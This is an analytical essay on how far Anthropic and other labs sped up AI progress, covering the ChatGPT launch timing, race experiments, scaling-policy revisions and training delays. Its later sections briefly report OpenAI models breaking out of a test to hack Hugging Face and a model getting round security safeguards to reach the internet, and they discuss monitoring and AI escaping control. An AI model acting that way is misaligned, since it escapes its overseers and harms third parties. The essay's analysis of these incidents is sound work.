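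On average, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but the difference was negligible, at 0.03 standard deviations. Players' choices in a separate gambling task did not predict their behaviour in the race.

The researchers added the 10% version after seeing how people played the other two. Its results differed from theirs by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. But 69% of the players in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The differences between the three versions were not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other traits.

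The competitor's last move was a much better predictor. If the competitor had just chosen unsafe development, the odds that a player would choose it too were about 2.4 times as high. A player who would otherwise have chosen it half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, a player's odds of playing unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. This was only just statistically significant, and only in a regression that included the player's opening move. After a round in which the player had been unsafe, players who were ahead were instead estimated to be more likely to play unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, and they warn that the results don't show that one move caused the next.

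Nobody in the experiment played alone or against two competitors, so it can't show what effect an additional company has. A player who lost the race was also safe from any setback, whereas an AI disaster could kill people at every company and everyone else. Players risked a few pounds over about nine rounds and had no employees, investors or regulators to answer to.

The experiment is more useful as evidence about imitation, which could work for or against a careful entrant. Players tended to take risks after seeing a competitor take them, and were more likely to switch to safe development after a competitor had been safe. Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated populations of players who copy whichever strategies earn most. When selection was strong, the most successful strategy was to start safe and then copy the competitor if the maximum chance of a setback was 90%, but to start unsafe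 and then copy if it was 60%. The race to the top depends on companies behaving more like the players who start safe and then copy, and on companies seeing what their rivals are doing about safety.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), a follow-up, extends the game to more than two companies but uses language models as the players. The models' strategies were more extreme than people's, so they are a poor guide to how the managers of two AI companies would react to a third.

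## Evidence on how much sooner AI arrived

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about fifteen weeks earlier than it had been planning. This is the best evidence that one AI company's existence changed another's timetable. The Reuters report in Daily Sabah cites four people familiar with the matter, who said OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023 with its next model, GPT-4. In mid-November, OpenAI heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot. Altman told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible, and one of the four remembered the order as "we got to ship this in two weeks".

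OpenAI did release GPT-4 in March, on the 14th. If it would otherwise have kept to its plan, the rumours led it to release ChatGPT about three and a half months early. But people who worked at OpenAI have given several other reasons for the hurry.

### Why OpenAI hurried

Reuters published its report in June 2026, when the two companies were competing to reach the stock market first and insiders had reason to remember the rivalry vividly. But The New York Times had told much the same story in early 2023, in an article reprinted by Khaleej Times as *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*. Its three sources said that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 and a few chatbots early that year. Some executives then worried that rivals would upstage them with their own chatbots. They also thought that feedback on an older model would help them improve the new one. The article doesn't name the rivals,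 but Karen Hao's book, like Reuters, attributes the hurry to rumours about Anthropic.

These accounts all rely on unnamed insiders, some of whom may be the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The Times article is the most useful because it appeared about two months after the launch, when memories were fresh and few people outside the industry had heard of Anthropic.

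People who spoke under their own names talked less about rivals. In Kahn's *The inside story of ChatGPT* (2023), Greg Brockman recalls that early testers didn't take to the chatbot because they didn't know what to talk to it about. OpenAI tried building expert chatbots for particular professions instead, but lacked the data, and released the general one almost as a last resort. According to a Forbes report quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI changed its mind in November, as image generators such as Stable Diffusion were greatly increasing interest in AI. Two OpenAI researchers told The Verge, in *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), that the co-founder John Schulman cast the deciding vote. Some colleagues wanted to wait for GPT-4, but Schulman and Altman thought it important to give people access to AI quickly.

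Most of this is compatible with the rumours. The failure of the expert chatbots explains why OpenAI fell back on a general one, and Schulman's views explain why he favoured an early release, but neither explains a sudden two-week deadline. Stable Diffusion might explain it. That model came from a company that had entered the field for reasons other than fear of AI, so OpenAI would have felt some pressure even if Anthropic had never existed. OpenAI was also raising money at the time, though it told Kahn that the timing was a coincidence.

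Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said that executives spent an entire meeting a few weeks before the launch debating whether to release ChatGPT at all (OODA Loop, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch, Dev Day*). So they were already considering an early release, perhaps before the rumours arrived. The rumours most likely determined the date of a launch that some people at OpenAI already wanted. If so, Anthropic's existence brought ChatGPT forward by between a few weeks and three and a half months.

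The deadline also affected how carefully OpenAI could test the product. According to The Verge, engineers had built most of the system but had not tested it for security weaknesses, so they cancelled their Thanksgiving plans and spent much of the two weeks doing so. They did not think much was at stake. In a staff poll, most people guessed that ChatGPT would attract between 10,000 and 50,000 users, but it passed a million within five days.

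### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

Anthropic had a working chatbot, Claude, months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. *Anthropic* (Singh, 2026) describes an argument among the company's roughly 50 employees in the summer of 2022 about whether to release it. Some feared that if Claude succeeded, other labs would rush out their own chatbots and spend less time testing them. Amodei shared enough of that fear to hold Claude back.

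In a podcast interview reported by NDTV, he later said that Anthropic had worried about starting an arms race and had waited until somebody else started one, so that "probably the world gained a few months". He added that waiting had been very expensive and had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. A document from March 2023 supports part of this account. In it, Anthropic wrote that it tried to be careful about demonstrating new capabilities, and that it had begun to offer Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed.

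Amodei's figure of a few months compares what happened with a history in which Anthropic released Claude in the summer of 2022. If Claude had caused as much excitement then as ChatGPT later did, the boom would have started four or five months earlier. A critic who wishes Anthropic had never existed is comparing what happened with a history in which there were no rumours in November. OpenAI might then have kept to its plan, and the boom would have started in March 2023. Both comparisons can be right, because holding Claude back may have delayed the boom by a few months and building it may have brought the boom forward by up to three and a half months.

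The second comparison is the relevant one for judging whether Anthropic should have entered the field. OpenAI's executives reacted to Claude without having seen it, but a handful of Anthropic's partners, including Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo, had been testing it for months before Anthropic introduced it in March 2023.

One participant in an online discussion objected that OpenAI, not Anthropic, chose to launch ChatGPT and cause the wave of hype. That is a fair point about blame, but it doesn't change how much sooner AI arrived, since a company can speed up a rival without doing anything wrong.

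### When a capability exists before anyone can buy it

When ChatGPT came out, OpenAI had a better model, GPT-4, nearly ready after months of testing. GPT-3.5, the model inside ChatGPT, had finished training in early 2022, and Neuron Makers, an unsigned history of the field, notes that software developers could already use it through OpenAI. Delaying ChatGPT until March 2023 would have delayed the public's discovery of what these models could do, but not the models themselves.

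Whether the end of training or the public release is the date that matters depends on the danger. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack generally has to wait for the release. But an AI system can speed up AI research or escape its developers' control as soon as they finish training it. In 2026, Anthropic had its Mythos-class models four months before the public did. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company has started an experiment in which, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving later ones.

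An early release can still make later capabilities arrive sooner, mainly by attracting money. ChatGPT greatly improved OpenAI's finances. Documents that Kahn saw projected revenue of just under $30 million and a loss of about $545 million for 2022, but OpenAI expected revenue to pass $1 billion in 2024. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $10 billion more, and venture capital firms rushed to buy shares from OpenAI's employees.

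Some of this money would have come anyway. Microsoft had already invested $3 billion, $2 billion of it undisclosed, and OpenAI had begun raising its new round before ChatGPT went on sale or became famous. GPT-4's release in March would also have impressed investors. So the three and a half months better measure how much sooner the public and the wider industry took notice of AI than how much sooner OpenAI could afford its next model.

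### GPT-2, GPT-3 and the growth of models

The work at OpenAI before 2021 probably affected capabilities more than anything in November 2022, but its effect is harder to date. 字母榜's *阿莫迪* (2026), a Chinese profile of Amodei, identifies two turning points since the invention of the transformer and places him at the front of both. The first was the discovery of scaling laws, which made increasing the size of models a dependable way to improve them. The second was the rise of AI coding, which allowed models to speed up the research that produces their successors.

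GPT-2 was an early example of a company spreading an idea while withholding the product. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 with an invented news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, which the model had written from a two-sentence prompt. OpenAI at first held back the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because people might use it to mass-produce false stories, and released smaller versions in stages. Wired ran a headline calling it too dangerous to make public. Competitors could still learn from the coverage that a larger language model could write a convincing article, which was very useful for them to know.

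GPT-3 may have arrived about a year ahead of the trend in computing power. Anthropic says some of its future founders noticed in the mid-2010s that the computing power used for the largest models was growing about tenfold a year. The one-year estimate assumes that GPT-3's computing power grew in proportion to its tenfold jump in parameters.

That estimate depends on what the trend would have been without the labs. DeepMind and OpenAI trained some of the largest systems of those years, so they helped to create the tenfold growth. If the largest models would have grown only threefold a year without them, a tenfold jump would equal about two years of growth, since 3 × 3 is 9, and more if growth had been even slower. The calculation mainly shows that people could reasonably disagree by several years about how early the same model was.

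Rivals' behaviour is better evidence. DeepMind announced Gopher, a larger model than GPT-3, in December 2021. Google announced PaLM, which was larger still, in April 2022, and Meta released a model with as many parameters as GPT-3 that May. All three groups had seen GPT-3 by then, so the dates don't show when they would have built such models without it. But they trained these models before ChatGPT came out, which makes it less likely that OpenAI was many years ahead of them. Google did hold back from offering a chatbot to the general public until after ChatGPT's release.

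### Google's response

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google managers declared a "code red" and sped up work on many AI products, and by early 2023 more than a dozen were on the way, according to Khaleej Times. Baidu, the Chinese search company, was preparing to release a chatbot in March.

Google feared that ChatGPT would hurt its search business. In Kahn's account, search brought in about 60% of Google's revenue, and Microsoft was planning to build ChatGPT into its own search engine, which had about 3% of the market. Google's managers had known for years that language models were improving, but they had never faced a popular product that might take away their main source of income. This helps explain why Google responded to GPT-3 with research models but rushed to release products after ChatGPT, even though the technology had changed much less than its audience.

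In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the merger would speed up the company's progress. The merged group went on to build Gemini, a single family of large models. Jeff Dean had proposed a similar pooling of effort after GPT-3, but Google turned it down and took a similar step only after ChatGPT. Evidence of this kind is rare in the history of AI, and it strongly suggests that ChatGPT made Google concentrate its effort sooner than it otherwise would have.

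Nobody outside Google knows how much sooner ChatGPT led the company to merge Google Brain and DeepMind. Running two large groups with overlapping work was expensive, and the rising cost of training might have forced a merger in 2024 or 2025 regardless of what OpenAI did. Anthropic is also responsible for only part of the effect. If rumours about Claude brought ChatGPT's release forward by three and a half months, they brought Google's alarm forward by about the same amount. OpenAI's responsibility is much greater, because without it a product like ChatGPT might not have appeared for years.

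### Reasoning models and coding

Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have each put competitive pressure on the other. OpenAI was first with reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. Three people told Reuters that Amodei moved researchers onto such models around late 2024, after he saw OpenAI's early success. Because Anthropic was following OpenAI, the technique would probably have arrived just as soon without Anthropic, though OpenAI might have had less competition in using it.

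The roles reversed at the end of 2025, when Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code, its tool for programmers. OpenAI responded by focusing more on business software and moving resources into its own coding product, Codex. Daily Sabah quotes Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI model-ranking company Arena, as saying that OpenAI will probably follow every Anthropic release with one of its own soon after, "and vice versa".

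A race over coding matters more than a race over chatbots because AI companies use coding tools to build AI. If competition made these tools better six months sooner, later models would probably come sooner too. But AI coding tools existed before Claude Code. Before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI had turned a GPT model into a coding system, the first Codex, and Microsoft was selling a programming assistant based on it. To compete with Claude Code, OpenAI took some resources from other work. Claude Code's success shows that Anthropic changed what OpenAI worked on, but it is weaker evidence that Anthropic increased the total amount of work.

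Competition has since affected how Anthropic describes its future. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing for investors, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this. Claims about competitors in such filings deserve more weight than claims in an essay because investors can sue over false ones. But companies also use these filings to list every risk they can think of, so the passage shows that Anthropic feels competitive pressure, but not that this pressure has changed the timing of any AI development.

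A reader commenting on Anthropic's 2023 statement, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, had heard from an employee that the company wanted to be near the front but not at it, to avoid speeding up the race. The reader was sceptical, and thought OpenAI and Anthropic were already "nontrivially accelerating AI hype and progress" by competing with each other.

### Three to five months

The most specific published guess about Anthropic's effect comes from a critic debating a defender of careful AI labs online in 2023. He estimated that over the previous nine months, Anthropic's existence had led to two significant new features and brought advanced AI forward by three to five months. He thought Anthropic had hardly any peers, because Google had not been a serious competitor since ChatGPT came out. He argued that without Anthropic, OpenAI could have relaxed, first with ChatGPT and then with GPT-4,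 but that it would now have to respond to Anthropic's new model, which could take in about 75,000 words at once.

His figure rested mostly on his belief that both ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out earlier than they would have without Anthropic. Accounts published since then support him about ChatGPT but not about GPT-4, which OpenAI had planned for early 2023 before it heard the rumours and then released in March. Anthropic already existed when OpenAI made that plan and may have influenced it, but no published account describes such an influence.

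The defender's main objection was that releasing a product some months early does not bring advanced AI forward by as many months. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, its researchers would have kept training larger models. The companies already competing had enough money to work at nearly full speed until GPT-4 came out. Politicians would also have taken notice of AI later, which would have been a setback for anyone who hopes that regulation will slow it down.

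The two also disagreed about what attracts investment. If investment depends on how long ago a famous product appeared, releasing ChatGPT earlier brought investment forward. If it depends on how capable the best visible models are, ChatGPT's release date hardly mattered as long as GPT-4 came out on time. The defender thought investment depended partly on each.

The critic answered that three months was a minimum, because each early step speeds up the following ones. The defender saw no reason for that, since the same demonstrations and investments would have happened anyway, only later. Suppose dangerous AI requires a thousand times as much computing power as today's models and the amount used grows fourfold a year, so that dangerous AI arrives in five years. An event that moves the whole process forward by three months makes it arrive three months sooner, as the defender said. But an event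 that permanently raises growth to fivefold a year makes it arrive in 4.3 years, about eight months sooner. The critic's argument requires the second kind of event. ChatGPT might have been one, because it drew so many companies into the field, or it might only have started the boom early. A difference of three and a half months in its release date seems much more likely to have changed when the boom started than to have permanently changed the growth rate.

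The defender wrote that he had himself worried about these effects in mid-2022, but became less worried after ChatGPT's release because one more competitor could then speed up AI development much less. By that reasoning, if Anthropic did harm by making AI arrive sooner, it did most of it in its first two years.

One writer later argued that Claude 3, which Anthropic released in 2024, was unlikely to make OpenAI release its next model sooner, because it was only slightly better than the models already available. He acknowledged that OpenAI's researchers might learn where to look from a rival's results, and guessed that this could bring AI forward by three months at worst. He also pointed out that a company that releases a model three months early is likely to save the time by cutting testing, because it can't easily shorten training if it wants to beat its rival.

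### Six months, five years or a decade

Other guesses cover the whole movement of people worried about AI, including its influence on the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In another online discussion in 2023, one participant said he would guess that the movement had sped AI up by 6 to 48 months, but had the impression that a well-known critic of the labs put the effect at more than a decade. The critic replied that a decade was too extreme, and gave only about a 3% chance that the effect was that large. Another person, who was "very angry" about what had happened, put the expected effect at around five years. A fourth had thought that people had 10 to 40 years in mind, and was surprised that the figure was so low.

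So hardly anyone who took part argued that AI had arrived a decade sooner. They mainly disagreed over whether it was a few months or about five years, and that depended on what had been holding AI back. The man who guessed 6 to 48 months accepted that the worried founders might have made people start serious work on AGI ten years earlier. But he thought they had brought forward the start of that work much more than the arrival of AGI. Without them, he argued, gamers would still have paid for better chips, and cheaper chips would have let more and more people try training larger models until one of them convinced an investor. He also thought recent progress had come largely from trying things out on better hardware. If it had instead required a long series of ideas, each depending on the last, starting later would have delayed AGI much more.

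The critic partly agreed. He expected computing power to become cheap enough for someone to try today's methods within a decade, so he rejected larger estimates. Another participant listed well-known researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever, who would have worked on AI even if the safety movement had never existed.

None of these people had done a detailed calculation. They based their figures on their general views of how technology develops, but they know the history well enough for the figures to be some evidence. Strikingly, most of them chose numbers below five years, although they disagreed strongly about whether the labs were a mistake. Even the lowest estimates matter a good deal to anyone who thinks that each year of safety research greatly reduces the danger.

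### Why trend lines can't settle it

Any effect the labs had on the pace of AI progress might appear as a bend in a graph of that progress, and several groups keep such graphs. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. In 2025, METR reported that this length had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, written in January 2026, cited METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. Newer models have far exceeded that figure.

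At that pace, three and a half months is half a doubling, or a factor of about 1.4. If everything had happened that much later, a model tested on the same day would have managed tasks of about 2.8 hours instead of four. METR's margin of error for a single model is wider than that difference, so an effect of the size the critic claimed for Anthropic would be too small to detect in the data even if it were real.

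If new labs had brought AI forward by several years, the effect would be large enough to see, but nobody can observe how AI would have developed without them. The graphs begin after DeepMind and OpenAI were already at work. After 2022, investors spent more, chipmakers improved their products, researchers discovered how to train reasoning models, and AI tools began to help with the research, all at around the same time. Some of these changes were reactions to a particular lab, and others would have happened anyway. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power used to train leading models, estimated in 2024 that it had been growing four to five times a year. Anthropic's founders had measured tenfold annual growth in the 2010s. The estimates differ largely because the two groups counted different models over different years, so the lower figure doesn't show that the arrival of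 OpenAI and Anthropic slowed AI down.

Graphs of the best model available also don't show how close the runners-up are. If the leading American companies are only a few months apart, as Amodei says, removing the leader from the graph on any given date would set the record back by only those few months, provided the others had behaved the same way. The graphs don't show whether the others would have worked more slowly with nobody to chase, or faster after winning the leader's customers and researchers.

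### Records that would show more

Dated documents show what a rival changed much better than graphs do. For ChatGPT, the most useful would be OpenAI's launch plan from October or early November 2022 and the messages in which executives changed it. If the plan still listed a March launch on the day the rumours arrived and a November launch the next day, there would be little doubt that the rumours moved the date. If executives had already been discussing a November launch, Anthropic would be responsible for bringing it forward by only a week or two.

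Lawsuits can make such documents public, as they already have for OpenAI's founding. A former executive also recently testified in a deposition that OpenAI's board considered a merger with Anthropic in 2023 only "extremely briefly". Sworn testimony about the ChatGPT launch would be better evidence than more anonymous interviews, especially if lawyers asked what OpenAI would have done without the rumours.

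Microsoft's papers could show whether ChatGPT's launch led it to put another $10 billion into OpenAI. The company must have recorded its reasons and when it decided. If it had settled the main terms before ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022, the launch can't explain the investment. Notes kept by Anthropic's early backers might show whether they would otherwise have funded another AI company or kept their money out of the field. Google's budgets for large models in 2021 and 2022 would show how far Dean's idea had progressed before the code red.

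Two recent delays could also help show whether AI companies hurry because of one another. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI put off training its most powerful models in September 2026 after one of its models got round security safeguards and gained access to the internet. On 30 November Anthropic announced that its next training run would wait until January. If companies hurry because of their rivals, news of a delay at one should lead the others to hurry a little less. If they hurry for their own reasons, they should carry on as before or try to overtake the delayed company. The two delays came so close together that their effects will be hard to separate, but the companies' training schedules from before and after 30 November would show whether any of them changed plans on hearing of Anthropic's delay.

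## Whether founders kept their limits and rivals copied them

To make AI safer by entering the field, a company has to stay careful even when caution hurts its business, and its rivals have to copy its precautions. If either condition fails, the company has mostly added one more competitor. These conditions are easier to check than whether the labs' entry sped up the danger, because the labs published many of their promises and dated the revisions.

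### DeepMind, OpenAI and the people who paid for them

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders asked for an ethics board as well as the pledge on military use. Google never named the board's members. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, and that Google had ended the talks. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Hassabis co-wrote the accompanying blog post, arguing that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. DeepMind's founders could set conditions while Google still wanted to buy the company, but they had little to bargain with after the sale.

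In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stand aside for a careful rival, typically once that rival had a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI within two years. OpenAI has never announced that a rival met this condition. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching their most serious capability thresholds within two years, including a dramatic acceleration of AI research. OpenAI went on competing. It could argue that this wouldn't be AGI, or that Anthropic doesn't share its values. Such a promise is very hard to break because the company that made it also decides whether the condition has been met.

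OpenAI's corporate form changed more visibly. In 2019 the non-profit set up a company that could pay its first investors up to 100 times their money. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI still said that the non-profit could override any for-profit interests and even cancel obligations to shareholders if safety required it. In October 2025 it turned the company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on returns. The non-profit kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the board. OpenAI had also promised 20% of its computing power for safety research, but it disbanded the team meant to use it in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month that the team had never received that much.

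### What Anthropic said about the frontier

Anthropic's early assurances that it would not advance the frontier were mostly private, which makes them hard to check. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was astonished that sophisticated early investors had believed Amodei when he told them the company would not advance the frontier. Another had pressed Anthropic's employees about what he took to be a broken promise, and many of them disputed that it had been broken. But he says they told him more than a dozen times that the responsible scaling policy, by contrast, was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it.

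Anthropic follows no such limit on its capabilities today, because Amodei argues that the company has the most good influence when it leads. Its scaling policy is therefore the better test of whether it keeps its word.

### How a duty to pause became a freedom to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy on 19 September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's statement that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

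Anthropic's scaling policy allowed exceptions from the beginning, and Williams and Freund trace them through the policy's footnotes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, which took effect in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Any careless competitor with a good enough model could meet that condition.

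Anthropic's (2026) online version history also records smaller changes. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, it narrowed the list of thieves those safeguards had to stop. The list had previously left out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but it now left out sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic called the revision minor. It looks worse because the standard was about to apply, although Karnofsky thinks that stopping technically skilled employees from stealing a model was never realistic in the time available.

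The policy did change Anthropic's behaviour. To meet the third level, the company had to make its models resist attempts to trick them into helping with chemical or biological weapons. This took filters, changes to the systems that serve customers, decisions about which customers to exempt, and cooperation from staff who had other priorities. Karnofsky believes the company would not have achieved this without something very like the scaling policy. He is unsure whether it was worth all the effort, which makes his testimony more credible.

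On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which kept the company's existing safeguards but removed the language that implied a pause. Protecting its models against theft by the most capable states' hackers became a recommendation to the whole industry instead of something Anthropic would do regardless of what others did. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not match them, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

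If a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the old policy required the company to publish a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own aims. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed that threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one.

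### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Tests of dangerous abilities had turned out to be ambiguous, so a model could be too capable to call safe even when there was no convincing evidence that it was dangerous. Governments had become less interested in regulating AI. The company also might be unable to meet the later requirements alone, and it cited a RAND report's judgement that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training while competitors pressed ahead.

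Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change for about a year, does not present it as a regrettable necessity. He helped develop the idea of scaling policies with METR in 2023, and says the main goals were to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out rules that governments could later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. A voluntary pause by careful companies, he says, was never one of them. He also thinks the old policy had begun to distort Anthropic's judgement, because staff had a strong reason not to declare a model dangerous if doing so would have forced the company to stop for years.

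Karnofsky's critics in the comments replied that this was not what Anthropic's employees had told them. They said people had relied on the promise to pause, and had even chosen careers because of it. One argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky asked for specifics about who had promised what to whom, but accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Mowshowitz thinks the company now relies on arguments that it finds reasonable. He still prefers breaking a commitment openly to breaking it quietly just before a release.

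The critics have the stronger argument about the promise, and Anthropic has a fair case about the policy. The text did include a way out, but a footnote is a poor defence when staff have been telling outsiders that the policy binds them. Williams and Freund changed their minds in Anthropic's favour on balance, partly because they had never expected it to pause, but that reason weakens the case for entering the field to make it safer. Anthropic kept the parts of its promise that it could keep without much sacrifice, and gave up the duty to stop at about the time when stopping might have lost it the lead. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, as any company is.

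### Restraint that cost something

Anthropic used the freedom in November 2026, when it put off pretraining its next model. It did so alone, nine months after Kaplan said that stopping alone would help nobody. The delay is set to last weeks, on terms Anthropic chose itself, and Amodei says he will extend it if the company is not satisfied by January.

How much the delay set Anthropic back is uncertain. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not think the delay would ruin the company. The same article gives METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a year's worth of progress at the old pace takes 26 weeks,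 or 32 with a six-week delay. The delay may therefore be a real sacrifice in a close race and still leave AI arriving much sooner than anyone at Anthropic had planned for in 2025.

The 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model for research on its successors is smaller still. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop. He supposes that self-improvement might need six more generations of Claude to become extremely dangerous, in which case the waits would total 84 days. Amodei calls the wait a first small step.

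Anthropic held back the Mythos models from February to June, which is stronger evidence because it had a finished product that customers would have paid for. Its strict biological safeguards also cost it sales. Amodei's list in Mowshowitz includes two other expensive decisions, a clash with the US Department of War and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund.

It is harder to judge how much Anthropic gave up by supporting SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the Californian bill on 8 September 2025, three weeks before the governor signed it. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which Anthropic had done for two years, so complying was easier for Anthropic than for a company without one. Anthropic did face political opposition, since the Trump adviser David Sacks accused it of using regulation to slow its rivals. But Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic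 was the first company to write a separate, weaker framework for complying with the law, with no binding rules on how it uses its models internally. Amodei defended both this framework and the new scaling policy as necessary flexibility.

Anthropic has gone further with outside evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive access like an employee's, and that METR would publish its results. The arrangement had its first test three weeks later, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic explained that the removed details could speed up other developers. Worry about a race would be a legitimate reason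 for the redactions, but readers can't tell from the outside whether Anthropic made them for that reason or to help it win, though they know about the redactions only because Anthropic had agreed that METR could disclose them.

OpenAI made its largest sacrifice after its models broke out of a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It stopped part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, was still on hold. New monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it watched. OpenAI also slowed work on a model called Astra because of its hacking abilities, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)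 suggests that no leading lab had slowed a model for this reason before. OpenAI released Astra in mid-November.

Unlike Anthropic in November, OpenAI was responding to its own accident. Even so, OpenAI accepted delays at least as long as Anthropic's, although critics regard OpenAI as less careful and Anthropic was founded to be more careful than OpenAI.

### Who published a framework, and when

The safety frameworks are the best place to look for imitation, because they are public, dated and similar in form. Anthropic had the first. By early 2026, according to Williams and Freund, 11 other companies had adopted one. The first versions from five large developers compare as follows:

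| Company | First version | Dangers it covered | What the company would do if safeguards were not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Catastrophic misuse; AI acting on its own | Pause training or release |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; AI acting on its own | Release nothing above "medium" risk; develop nothing further above "high" |
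| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | AI acting on its own; biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI research | Put development or release on hold, or add other protections |
| Meta | February 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Stop development at "critical" risk |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; AI acting on its own | Pause development and release |

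Anthropic claims that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted their frameworks within a few months of its own. The claim is more accurate for OpenAI, which took three months, than for DeepMind, which took eight.

All five companies promised to look for dangerous abilities and to hold back a model that had them until protections were ready. They differed in which dangers they counted and how they graded them, so nobody simply copied Anthropic's text. But DeepMind's first framework used two of the same numbers. Anthropic had promised to test its models every three months and to leave a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective computing power. DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and after every three months of fine-tuning. Nothing about the dangers requires those numbers, so DeepMind's staff had probably read Anthropic's policy or worked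 from the same advice.

### Other reasons for the resemblance

The advice may have come from METR. Karnofsky says that he and METR developed the idea of scaling policies in 2023 and pitched it to companies. An outside organisation with no model of its own therefore did much of what defenders credit to a careful competitor. Anthropic still showed that a company could adopt such a policy and stay in business, which METR could not have done. Another company might have gone first if Anthropic had not existed, but no other company had done so when METR was pitching the idea.

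Governments were also pressing AI companies to adopt such policies. Before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Britain asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies, and its guidance began with "responsible capability scaling". OpenAI announced on 26 October that it was preparing a policy, five weeks after Anthropic released its own and a few days before the summit. We can't tell from the timing whether OpenAI was responding to Anthropic, to the British government, or to both.

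A summit deadline can explain why most of the later adopters published safety frameworks. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed that, in the extreme, they would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below their own limits. DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs within about a week of the Paris summit, more than 16 months after Anthropic published its own.

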